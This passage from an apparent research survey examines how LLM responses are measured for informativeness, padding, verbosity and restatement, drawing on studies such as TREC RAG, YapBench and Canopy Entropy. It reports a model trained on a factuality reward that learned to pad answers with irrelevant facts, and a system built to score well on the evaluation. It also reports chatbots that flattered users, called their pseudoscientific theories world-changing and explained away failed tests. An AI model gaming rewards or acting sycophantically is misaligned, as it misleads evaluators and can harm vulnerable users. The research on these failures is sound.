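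The researchers compared automatic and human scores using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly they rank the systems and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When NIST assessors edited machine-drafted nuggets and then marked the answers themselves, the tau between their ranking and the fully automatic one was 0.887. Ignoring ties, the two methods put about 94 percent of pairs of systems in the same order. Tau was 0.727 when people also wrote the nuggets from scratch, though that comparison covered only 20 questions. An earlier comparison over 21 questions, in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), gave 0.783.

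Agreement was much weaker on single questions. In the condition with edited nuggets, the average tau within a question was 0.490, which means about 75 percent of pairs were ranked in the same order. It rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and the model only did the marking. Developers can therefore use the automatic score to judge which system is better overall, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer was good.

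The 2025 track used longer requests of several sentences. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again found that agreement on vital nuggets was weakest with full automation and strongest when only the marking was automatic. But similar rankings don't guarantee similar scores. In 2024, GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and the assessors marked the same edited nuggets, and GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to all 20 systems that both had marked. The assessors' top system got 0.39 from them and 0.48 from GPT-4.1, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing who or what did the marking.

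Because nugget recall doesn't penalize errors, the track also checks whether the cited document supports each sentence. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a related evaluation that combines nugget coverage and sentence support into one F1 score. But a support check can reward a sentence that only restates the user's request. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, a user is interested in the societal impact of sports, particularly athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence and business. One sentence of an answer calls this impact "multi-faceted", names the same four topics, and gets the top mark, "Full Support".

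Developers can also design a system to score well on the evaluation. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) tests this with a system called Crucible, which drafts its own nuggets in the style of the evaluation, searches for sentences that match them, and assembles a report from those sentences. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that Crucible clearly beat an earlier nugget-based system on measures from nugget recall to citation support. Some of that gain may be real, since looking for key facts is a reasonable way to write a report, but the scores alone cannot show how much.

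Nugget labels can also replace FActScore's equal weights. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses AutoNuggetizer's labels to weight each fact by its importance to the question.

### How much a claim says about its subject

A list of vital facts requires a judgment about each question. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the content of a claim without one, by asking how far it narrows down what it could be about. Let *E* be the set of all entities of the relevant type, such as people, and *E*<sub>c</sub> the set of those that fit the claim. Then

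$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log|E_c|}{\log|E|}$$

If every member of a set is equally likely, the logarithm of the set's size is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *I*(*c*) is therefore the fraction of the initial uncertainty that the claim removes. A claim that narrows a million people to a thousand scores 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, because the base-10 logarithms are 3 and 6. A claim that rules out half of the million scores about 0.05. "X is a person" scores 0 because it rules no one out, and a claim that fits only one person scores 1.

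Goren and colleagues use Wikidata, a public database of facts about real-world entities, to estimate the sizes of the sets. It listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

Goren and colleagues use the measure to study what happens when a model makes its uncertain claims vaguer. If someone was born in Leeds, changing "born in London" to "born in England" turns an error into a correct claim, and FActScore does not penalize the lost detail. Goren and colleagues track both the error rate and the share of information that remains. Across five models, replacing uncertain claims with vaguer ones produced lower error rates than deleting them, at comparable levels of retained information. The error rate was about 21 percent lower on average for biographies and 13 percent lower for LongFact prompts.

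In the coffee example, the measure would flag the generic claims that the entailment test couldn't reliably catch. "Customers weigh price" fits the customers of nearly any shop, so it should score close to 0. But the measure wouldn't flag the restatements. The claim that the shop raised the price of a one-kilogram bag from €20 to €23 on March 1 is highly specific, because it is true of very few shops, but the owner supplied it. Using both tests and a fact-check would leave claims 8 and 9.

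Nobody has validated that combination, and the measure itself has limits. It assumes that all candidates are equally likely, which real ones are not, and Wikidata covers well-known people far better than coffee roasters. The measure scores each distinct claim separately and adds the scores, so a text that gives someone's birthplace as London and their nationality as British gets credit twice for much the same information. Goren and colleagues compared their estimates with human judgment and web research. They recommend the measure for their experiments but not as a universal definition.

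### Factuality as a training reward

Weaknesses in a metric matter more once developers train models to maximize it. A team led from Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They first had to speed it up from about two minutes per response to under five seconds. Where *F* is the number of supported claims in a response and *T* the total, the reward is

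$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the response}]$$

The first term is roughly precision, and the second rewards detail. For the third, an LLM judge compares the response with one from the original model. The researchers dropped *K* from their evaluation, calling it "semi-arbitrary", and counted supported claims instead.

They tried several combinations of the terms. The results below are averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

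| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The model trained on precision and detail had the best precision but the worst win rate. It had learned to add correct general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) checks helpfulness separately to guard against this problem.

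Models can also raise their precision just by writing less. Before the reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten responses to each prompt. Precision rose to 55.9 percent, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The later training on precision alone, however, unexpectedly made responses more detailed. The "+1" in the first term, added to avoid dividing by zero, may have contributed, because with it a response consisting of one true claim scores 0.5, while one consisting of nine true claims scores 0.9.

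For their main model, Chen and colleagues chose the version that uses precision and the judge. It raised precision by 23 points and the number of supported claims by 23 percent, and GPT-4o still slightly preferred its responses. This is good evidence that a factuality reward can produce more correct information without losing relevance. But no people checked the results, and both training and evaluation used versions of VeriScore. The relevance check also depends on an LLM judge, which may be biased.

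The judge's vote adds only 0.1 in that version. The padded coffee response would score 9/11, or 0.82, on the first term, and a response with only the two useful claims would score 2/3, or 0.67. Even if the judge liked only the short response, the padded one would still win by 0.82 to 0.77. The "+1" matters much less for responses with 40 or so claims, as in these experiments, but a good answer to the coffee seller might need only two claims.

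## Measuring length and predictability: YapBench and entropy scores

Padding makes a response longer, and the words in it are often easy to guess. Some researchers therefore measure a text's length or predictability without checking its claims. This takes much less work than fact-checking, but it can miss a lot.

### YapBench

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts of three types, all of which need only a very short answer. For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. They revised or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer.

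| Type | Prompts | Example | Minimal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or empty message | 60 | :):):) | Could you clarify your question? |
| Short factual question | 126 | Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell |
| One-line coding task | 118 | Count lines in file.txt using wc | wc -l file.txt |

If a model's response has *L* characters and the minimal answer has *B*, then

$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\ L - B)$$

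"George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters and the minimal answer has 13, so its YapScore is 12. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median YapScores for the three types of prompt, and lower is better.

YapBench tested 76 models, some counted twice because they ran both with and without a reasoning mode. The YapIndex ranged from 23 to 1,427, with a median of about 274, or a few sentences more than necessary. The tests date from around the end of 2025, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

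| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | Coding tasks | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The tersest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was one of the oldest. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21. Few models were terse on every type of prompt. GPT-5 had the lowest score on factual questions but wrote far too much in response to unclear messages, while Grok 4.1 Fast did the reverse. Turning reasoning on had no consistent effect. It halved DeepSeek-V3.2's YapIndex, from 426 to 215, but tripled Qwen-Plus's, from 267 to 800.

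Models tend to fail differently on each type of prompt. When a message is unclear, they guess at what the user wants instead of asking. Given only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, a baseball player's jersey and a Spider-Man film. On factual questions, models add background. Asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 praised the question, told the story up to the 1945 Nobel Prize, and then summarized it. On coding tasks, models add explanations when a single command would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right command for checking a Git repository's status, then added sample output and several variations. Borisov and colleagues think these habits come partly from training, since people and LLM judges often favor longer answers.

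YapBench doesn't check whether responses are correct, because its questions are so easy that almost any assistant can answer them. That is reasonable for the answers, but not for the text around them. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, has a larger diameter than Mercury. The YapScore counts the characters in that mistake just as it would in a true sentence. It would also give a perfect 0 to "Mars" as an answer to which planet is the largest, because "Mars" is shorter than "Jupiter".

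Sometimes the extra text is useful. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation, not heat, makes a place a desert. Borisov and colleagues list this response among the failures, but without the explanation, a user who expected the Sahara might well think "Antarctica" was a mistake.

The coffee seller's question is outside the scope of YapBench, since people would not agree on one minimal answer to "What is going on?" But if the minimal answer were the two sentences about Harbour Beans and the comparison site, which have 166 characters, the full 633-character response would have a YapScore of 467, which rightly suggests a lot of padding. However, a response with only the false sentence about national coffee sales would score 0. And if the shop's checkout has also been rejecting cards, adding a sentence to tell the owner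 would make the score worse, even though that sentence might be the most valuable one in the response.

### What the extra text contains

A character count can't separate useful context from filler. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) tried to do so by hand in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*. They wanted to reduce models' energy use, which depends largely on how much text the models generate. Two of the researchers sorted the text of 500 responses, given by ten models to questions from five datasets, into six categories.

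| Category | What it covers | Share of text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | The direct answer, whether right or wrong | 42 |
| Additional helpful information | Context, such as a remark that Paris is a center of art | 21 |
| Irrelevant information | Text unrelated to the question, including runaway repetition | 18 |
| Explanation | The reasoning behind the answer | 11.5 |
| Conversational text | Politeness and offers of further help | 5.2 |
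| Redundant information | Repetition of something earlier in the response | about 2 |

The last figure is the remainder after subtracting the others. Both researchers marked the first 50 responses, and their markings overlapped fairly well (F1 = 0.76). They disagreed most about redundancy, because repetition was often mixed with new information.

The 18 percent for irrelevant text is a poor guide to today's assistants, because much of it came from older models in the Phi-3 and Llama 3 families, some of which often failed to stop. On one dataset the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, while Phi-3-mini's responses averaged 1,672. Responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini consisted mostly of minimal answers with some additional information. Removing all the conversational text, such as greetings and offers of help, would have shortened the responses overall by only about a twentieth, even though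 it is the easiest padding to notice.

None of the six categories is meant for restatements of the user's message. "Redundant" covers only repetition within the response, so the sentence in the coffee response that repeats the owner's figures does not clearly fit any category. The false claim about national sales would probably count as part of the minimal answer, because it looks like an explanation of the fall and the researchers did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

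Poddar and colleagues also instructed models to give only the minimal answer. This cut response length by up to 88 percent and energy use by up to 58 percent, and the responses matched the reference answers better. However, the researchers measured the match by overlapping words, with a penalty for extra ones, so shorter responses to questions with short reference answers would tend to score better anyway.

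### Verbosity compensation

Models also tend to write more when they are unsure of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this *verbosity compensation* and compare it to how people hesitate when uncertain. They gave 14 models questions with reference answers of one to three words, and told them to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could. They counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose.

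Some verbose responses repeated the question, and others added details or formatting. Some were vague, such as "It is very large" for the size of a dataset, when the correct answer was 3,029. Others listed several possibilities to raise the chance of including the right one, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" for the costumes that teenagers in a story had to wear, when the correct answer was bunny costumes.

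GPT-4o gave verbose responses to 29 percent of the questions on average, ranging from 15 percent on one dataset to 50 percent on another. The researchers measured accuracy by *recall*, here the share of the words in the reference answer that appear in the response. On average, recall was 12 percentage points higher for concise responses than for verbose ones, even though recall favors long responses, which have more chances to include the right words. There were exceptions, such as one dataset where Claude 3 Haiku's verbose responses had recall 9 points higher. More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps, and GPT-4o's average gap of 15.5 points was larger than most.

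The researchers also measured uncertainty in four of the models. For three open models they used *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigned lower probabilities to its own words. The fourth model's probabilities were not available, so they measured how much its answers varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly. In all four, longer responses were associated with greater uncertainty.

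Zhang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty can lengthen a response by changing how it starts. When a model is sure of the answer, it gives the answer's first word a high probability. When it is unsure, it spreads the probability over many words, and a safe opening, such as a word from the question, can become the most probable. A response that starts this way needs more words to become a complete sentence. Zhang and colleagues base this explanation on inspecting examples, not on an experiment.

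The study doesn't show that wordiness causes errors, because the concise and verbose responses were to different questions, and hard questions may produce both more errors and more words. But length can serve as a warning. The researchers had Mistral 7B, a small model, answer first, and passed the question to GPT-4o whenever the response was verbose. On questions about research papers, this reduced the share of verbose responses to 17 percent, compared with 64 percent for Mistral alone and 32 percent for GPT-4o alone.

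This warning works only when a few words are enough and the prompt makes that clear. In an ordinary chat, a response may be long because the question is complicated.

### Surprisal and entropy

Length treats every character alike, even though some words are much easier to predict than others. The *surprisal* of a word measures how unexpected it is. If a word had probability *p* before it appeared, its surprisal is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, measured in bits. Suppose a model has written "The comparison site has moved your bag to page" and gives the next word these probabilities:

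| Next word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| two | 1/2 | 1 |
| three | 1/4 | 2 |
| four | 1/8 | 3 |
| five | 1/8 | 3 |

*Entropy* is the average surprisal, with each word weighted by its probability:

$$H = \tfrac12(1)+\tfrac14(2)+\tfrac18(3)+\tfrac18(3) = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

This is as much uncertainty as a choice among about 3.4 equally likely words. If the model were certain of the next word, the entropy would be 0.

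*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains once something else is known, such as the user's message. Suppose half of all users mention the new page number in their messages, which makes the model certain of the next word. The other half don't, which leaves the entropy at 1.75 bits. The conditional entropy of the word given the message is then

$$\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(1.75) = 0.875 \text{ bits}$$

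This makes entropy look promising for detecting restatement. Text that repeats the user's message should be easy to predict from that message, so it should add few bits.

But unpredictable text is not necessarily informative. A random string of letters and spaces has about 4.75 bits per character, because each of the 27 symbols is equally likely. Such a string as long as the coffee response would have about 3,000 bits, and the owner would learn nothing from it. Entropy measures only how hard it is to guess the next symbol, whether or not the symbols mean anything.

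### Canopy Entropy

Even so, researchers can use entropy to test the common suspicion that training makes responses longer only by adding predictable filler. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, with *fine-tuned* versions of the same models, trained further to follow instructions.

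The researchers picture all the responses that a model could give to a prompt as a tree. Each point where the model chooses the next token is a fork, and stopping is one of the options. *Canopy Entropy* is the average total of the entropies at the forks along a path from the prompt to the end of a response. If *X* is the prompt, *N* the length of the response, *Y* its text, and *Z<sub>t</sub>* the choice at step *t* after the text so far, *G<sub>t</sub>*, then

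$$CE^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H(Z_t \mid G_t, X)\right] = H(N \mid X) + H(Y \mid N, X)$$

The right-hand side splits the total into uncertainty about the response's length and uncertainty about its content, given that length.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" or "No", each with probability 1/2. It always stops after "Yes", but after "No" it adds one of four equally likely one-word reasons and then stops. The first choice has an entropy of 1 bit. The choice of reason has an entropy of 2 bits but occurs only half the time, so the Canopy Entropy is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 bits.

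The total doesn't show whether the longer responses are padded. To test this, Cheng and colleagues divide the entropy along each path by its length to get entropy per token, then correlate that with length. In the example, "Yes" takes two steps, counting the stop, and has 1 bit of entropy, or 0.5 per step. "No" with a reason takes three steps and has 3 bits, or 1 per step. The longer response has more entropy per step, so the correlation is positive. If the model instead always followed "No" with the same four words, that response would take six steps and have only 1 bit, or about 0.17 per step. The correlation would then be negative, as one would expect from predictable padding.

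The researchers tested three pairs of models on four tasks. For each task, they generated 100 responses to each of 100 prompts so that they could compare long and short responses to the same prompt. The table gives the average correlation for each base model, then for its fine-tuned version.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.02 → 0.09 | −0.27 → 0.38 | −0.13 → 0.23 |
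| Coding | −0.41 → 0.61 | −0.38 → 0.26 | −0.27 → 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | 0.06 → 0.52 | −0.26 → −0.29 | −0.23 → 0.15 |
| Story writing | −0.27 → 0.16 | −0.24 → −0.13 | −0.17 → −0.02 |

The correlation was negative in 11 of the 12 cases for base models and positive in 9 of the 12 for fine-tuned ones. It was higher for the fine-tuned model in every comparison except Llama's sentence completion, where the small drop was within the margin of error. Longer responses from base models tended to be more predictable per token, while longer responses from fine-tuned models usually were not. This is evidence against the view that fine-tuning only adds padding, at least if padding means predictable text.

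The result compares long and short responses from the same model. Fine-tuned models had lower entropy per token than base models in all 12 comparisons, so the result doesn't mean that they put more information into each token. When writing stories, the base version of Gemma had the equivalent of 8.7 equally likely choices at each token, and the fine-tuned version had 2.2. In coding, the number fell from 3.2 to 1.04, which left the fine-tuned model with almost no uncertainty about the next token. Some of the contrast also arises because base models may continue a prompt as text instead of answering it. When the researchers added five worked examples to the prompts, the correlation still rose in most comparisons.

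Padding can also be unpredictable. The coffee response ends by advising the owner to look at the whole picture. A model could word that advice in hundreds of ways, which adds entropy without giving the owner any information.

Cheng and colleagues partly address this by using the distances between embeddings to measure how much responses to the same prompt differ in meaning. After controlling for length and other factors, they found that higher entropy per token went with greater differences in meaning, and that this relationship was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models. So the uncertainty that remains after fine-tuning seems to affect what a response means as well as how it is worded. But the measure compares 100 alternative responses, and a user normally reads only one. It also doesn't test whether the responses are correct, so 100 different wrong explanations for the fall in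 coffee sales would still count as diverse.

A more basic problem is that these scores measure the model's uncertainty, not the user's. An assistant that has looked up the comparison site will be almost certain that the bag is on page three, so the word "three" has an entropy near 0 even though it is news to the owner. The same assistant may be much less sure how to phrase its opening remark, which would then have higher entropy. A useful score would have to depend on what the owner already knows. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure factual accuracy or the quality people prefer.

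### Density and "slop"

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, compared automatic measures with the judgments of professional editors. "Slop" is a popular term for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. The researchers asked 19 experts, from computer scientists to writers, to define it, and sorted their answers into seven kinds of fault. One is low density, meaning little substance for the length of the text. Another is irrelevance, and their example is a runner who wants a faster marathon time but gets a list of the health benefits of running.

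Shaib and colleagues measured density in two ways. The first is the average entropy per token, calculated with GPT-2. They interpret a high average as a sign of low density, whereas Cheng and colleagues treat high entropy per token as a sign of information. The two measures are not quite the same, since GPT-2 is predicting text it didn't write, while Cheng and colleagues used the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. But it is hard to see why unpredictable text should be less dense. Names and dates are difficult to predict, so this measure might well count "Harbour Beans" and "March 4" against the coffee response.

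The second measure, *idea density*, estimates the number of ideas by counting verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, with some adjustments, and divides by the number of words. It also gives a misleading result for the coffee response. The sentence about Harbour Beans and the closing sentence about the whole picture each have 15 words. By a rough count, about five words in the first count as ideas, mainly because names, dates and other nouns are excluded, compared with about nine in the second. The emptiest sentence in the response therefore scores nearly twice as high as one of the two useful ones.

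People also find slop hard to judge consistently. Three experienced copy-editors marked faults in the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries, after first deciding whether each text was slop overall. On that overall judgement, agreement between pairs of editors was close to chance, from −0.12 to 0.11. On whether a text had a density problem, agreement was 0.17, or 0.55 on a measure that is less affected by differences in how often people use a label. The 0.55 is an average. Two of the editors agreed almost perfectly on that measure, at 0.94, but their agreement with the third was only 0.23 and 0.30.

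When the researchers combined the articles and answers, the editors' marks for all seven kinds of fault, including low density, helped predict which texts they called slop. Density and relevance mattered for news articles, while factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors for the short answers. This suggests that low density bothers readers more in long texts than in short ones.

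Automatic measures were much less successful. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the overall verdict from various sets of features, one of which included the density measures. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a text labeled as slop above one that was not, so guessing would score 0.5. Grammatical features alone, such as the complexity of noun phrases, gave the best results, 0.64 and 0.68 with two kinds of classifier. On just the news articles, the set of automatic text measures did best. These scores are too low for judging individual texts, though no classifier could do very well when editors disagree so much about what counts as slop.

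Language models did not match the editors' judgments either. When Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the editors' guide, the models called only 3 to 8 percent of the texts slop. The editors called about 35 percent slop, and the models' agreement with them was close to chance. When asked only about density in news articles, GPT-5 instead found low-density passages in every article, while the editors found them in about a third. Only 26 percent of the text it marked matched what the editors had marked for density, and it missed 92 percent of what they had marked.

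## Restating the user: emotional-support replies and harmful chat logs

A program with no knowledge of the world can keep a conversation going just by restating what the user says. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed this in 1966 with ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each message for keywords, replaced "my" with "your" and "me" with "you", and fitted the user's words into a stock sentence. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", it answered "your boyfriend made you come here". When it found no keyword, it gave a filler reply such as "please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

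ELIZA's answer about the boyfriend only repeats what the user had just said, so it adds no information. Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can say very little without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum reported that some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

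Therapists restate what patients say as part of *active listening*, which means showing a speaker that one has followed them. Suppose someone writes that they dread going to work now that a close colleague has left, and the reply is "It sounds as if you feel alone there." The writer may agree, or may answer that they are angry because the colleague never told them about leaving. Either way, the writer learns something about whether the listener understood, even if the reply contains nothing new about the world. But a restatement can be weak evidence of understanding, since the chatbot ELIZA could produce one by swapping a few pronouns.

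### Supportive replies

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models restate what the user said when replying to people seeking emotional support. It sorted the content of replies into ten "tactics".

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Empowerment | "You are going to get through this" |
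| Validation | "You're not overreacting" |
| Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Reappraisal | "That was out of your control" |
| Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Assistance | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |
| Questioning | "How are you feeling?" |

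In the first of two studies, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each replied to 101 Reddit posts. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote another 290 replies, as if to a close friend. Three raters marked the tactics phrase by phrase. Their agreement on a shared sample of 100 replies was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The second study used 1,000 other Reddit posts and newer versions of the models. For comparison, the researchers took the most popular human comment of at least 100 words under each post. This time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the replies. Its markings matched the human ones moderately well on the replies from the first study, with an average F1 of 0.70. The table gives the percentage of replies in the second study that used each of four tactics at least once.

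| Model | Paraphrasing | Validation | Advice | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 96.0 | 55.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8 | 89.1 | 54.6 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.2 | 94.6 | 81.0 | 48.0 |

Nearly every reply paraphrased the user, while the share that offered information ranged from a fifth to just over half. But a reply without "information" can still contain something new, because advice is a separate category. The figures measure only whether a tactic appeared, not how much of the reply it took up. And "paraphrasing" includes interpretations such as "You must be terrified", which the user's message may not imply.

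The information label can also make a reply look more useful than it is. Telling nervous flyers that flying is the safest form of travel would earn the label, though most of them have heard it many times. The coffee response would get the label for its remarks about how customers shop, even without the sentences about Harbour Beans and the comparison site.

Information was much more common in the first study, appearing in 94.1 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's replies and 88.1 percent of Qwen2.5's. The models, posts and marking all changed in the second study, and Claude's F1 for information was only 0.62, so some of the drop may come from the marking.

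### The template

The models also used the tactics in much the same order. A typical reply may open with sympathy, then paraphrase and validate, sometimes with encouragement. Next it gives advice and information, mixed with more paraphrasing, before alternating between reassurance and further advice. When someone posted about uncontrollable anger while playing a video game, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that it was sorry, restated the writer's anger and called the passion for the game understandable. It then gave a numbered list of suggestions, from taking breaks to seeing a therapist, with reassurance in between.

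Gueorguieva and colleagues found this template by searching the data from the first study, where it fitted 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies and 40 percent of the human ones. The second study is a better test because they had fixed the template beforehand. In that study, it fitted 60 to 83 percent of the models' replies but only 6 percent of the Reddit comments. It accounted for 81 to 92 percent of the sequence of tactics in the model replies it fitted.

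The template is quite loose, since most of its steps allow any mixture of three or four tactics. But it doesn't include self-disclosure, which appeared in 68 percent of the Reddit comments. This difference probably explains much of the gap between models and people in the second study. A stranger who writes "this happened to me too, and here is how it ended" also gives the reader a fact that rewording the post could not supply.

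### Do people like it?

The researchers asked 500 people to rate replies from the first study for empathy on a five-point scale, without telling them who had written each one. The models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human writers' replies averaged 3.71. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the human replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, while Llama's averaged only 147.

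Paraphrasing alone can't explain the ratings either, because 91 percent of the human replies in the first study also paraphrased the post. The researchers compared replies from different writers without adding or removing individual tactics, so the ratings don't show which part of the template people liked. The raters hadn't written the posts, so they could judge whether a reply sounded kind, but not whether it made the poster feel heard or told them anything new. An assistant's users usually know they are talking to an AI, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated the same reply as less empathic when told an AI had written it.

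Still, someone in distress may want to be understood more than informed, so a reply with no new claims can be good. The template is a problem when the person needs to hear something they have not already said. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that using the same template in every situation could contribute to *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users and flattering them even when they are wrong.

### Chat logs from users who reported harm

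In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 chatbot users who, according to the users or their families, had suffered psychological harm. The researchers found some of the users through a public survey and others through a support group. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

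The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses social isolation". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A score of at least 7 or 9, depending on the code, counted as a match.

Two of the codes are especially relevant here. A *reflective summary* restates the user's messages to show understanding, excluding summaries the user asked for and interpretations that add new content. A message *ascribes grand significance* if it claims that the user or the ideas in the chat have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. On average across the 19 users, Gemini identified reflective summaries in 36.3 percent of the chatbot's messages and grand significance in 37.5 percent.

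Both figures are probably too high. The researchers checked Gemini's work on 560 messages, 20 for each code. Its overall agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the annotators. But agreement was lower for these two codes: 0.355 for summaries and 0.237 for grand significance. The annotators confirmed only 3 of the 9 messages Gemini had marked as summaries, and 4 of the 13 it had marked as ascribing grand significance. If those proportions held throughout, each code would apply to about one message in eight. The samples are too small to correct the figures reliably, and Moore and colleagues think the human annotators were wrong about at least one of the rejected summaries.

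Moore and colleagues also noticed that chatbots often combined these tactics, though they did not count how often. A chatbot would rephrase the user's idea, extend it, and tell the user that it had grand implications. In one example, a user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot offered to explore the idea further and called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

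### Novel scientific theories

In 9 of the 19 logs, the user developed a new pseudoscientific theory. One user relied on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics and built further theories on it, while the chatbot compared them to geniuses.

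Restatement can make such a theory seem better supported than it is. When one user described a magnetic energy system, the chatbot answered that they had "essentially outlined" a system that stores magnetic field energy in a stable plasma arc. This reply only describes the proposed system in technical terms and doesn't test whether it could work, though it may sound like an expert's confirmation. The user may well find the new version clearer than their own. A later section covers experiments on whether people mistake that kind of clarity for insight.

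Claims that the user's idea is very important are different, because they add something to what the user wrote. The user's message does not entail that the idea will change physics, so a novelty score like NovAScore would count that claim as new. In these logs, such claims usually had no basis. A chatbot can also explain away useful evidence about an idea. After one user's first test failed to give the hoped-for result, the chatbot replied that this did not mean the idea was wrong, only that they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification".

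None of this shows that restatement or flattery caused the harm. The researchers included only logs that showed signs of delusion, and they had no ordinary conversations for comparison. Messages that ascribed grand significance tended to come before longer stretches of conversation. Flattery may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in an idea may draw out more flattery. Restatement is also common in ordinary supportive replies, so restatement alone isn't enough to identify a harmful conversation.

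*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then had five models respond to requests for personal advice, with and without information about each student. Overly agreeable responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by 45 percent when it had a short profile drawn from a student's chats, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable even after made-up conversations unrelated to the student, so any earlier conversation, whatever its content, may affect some models.

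### Does new content run out in long conversations?

The longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' collection had 5,067 messages. An assistant might have less to add as a conversation goes on, but few researchers have measured this directly.

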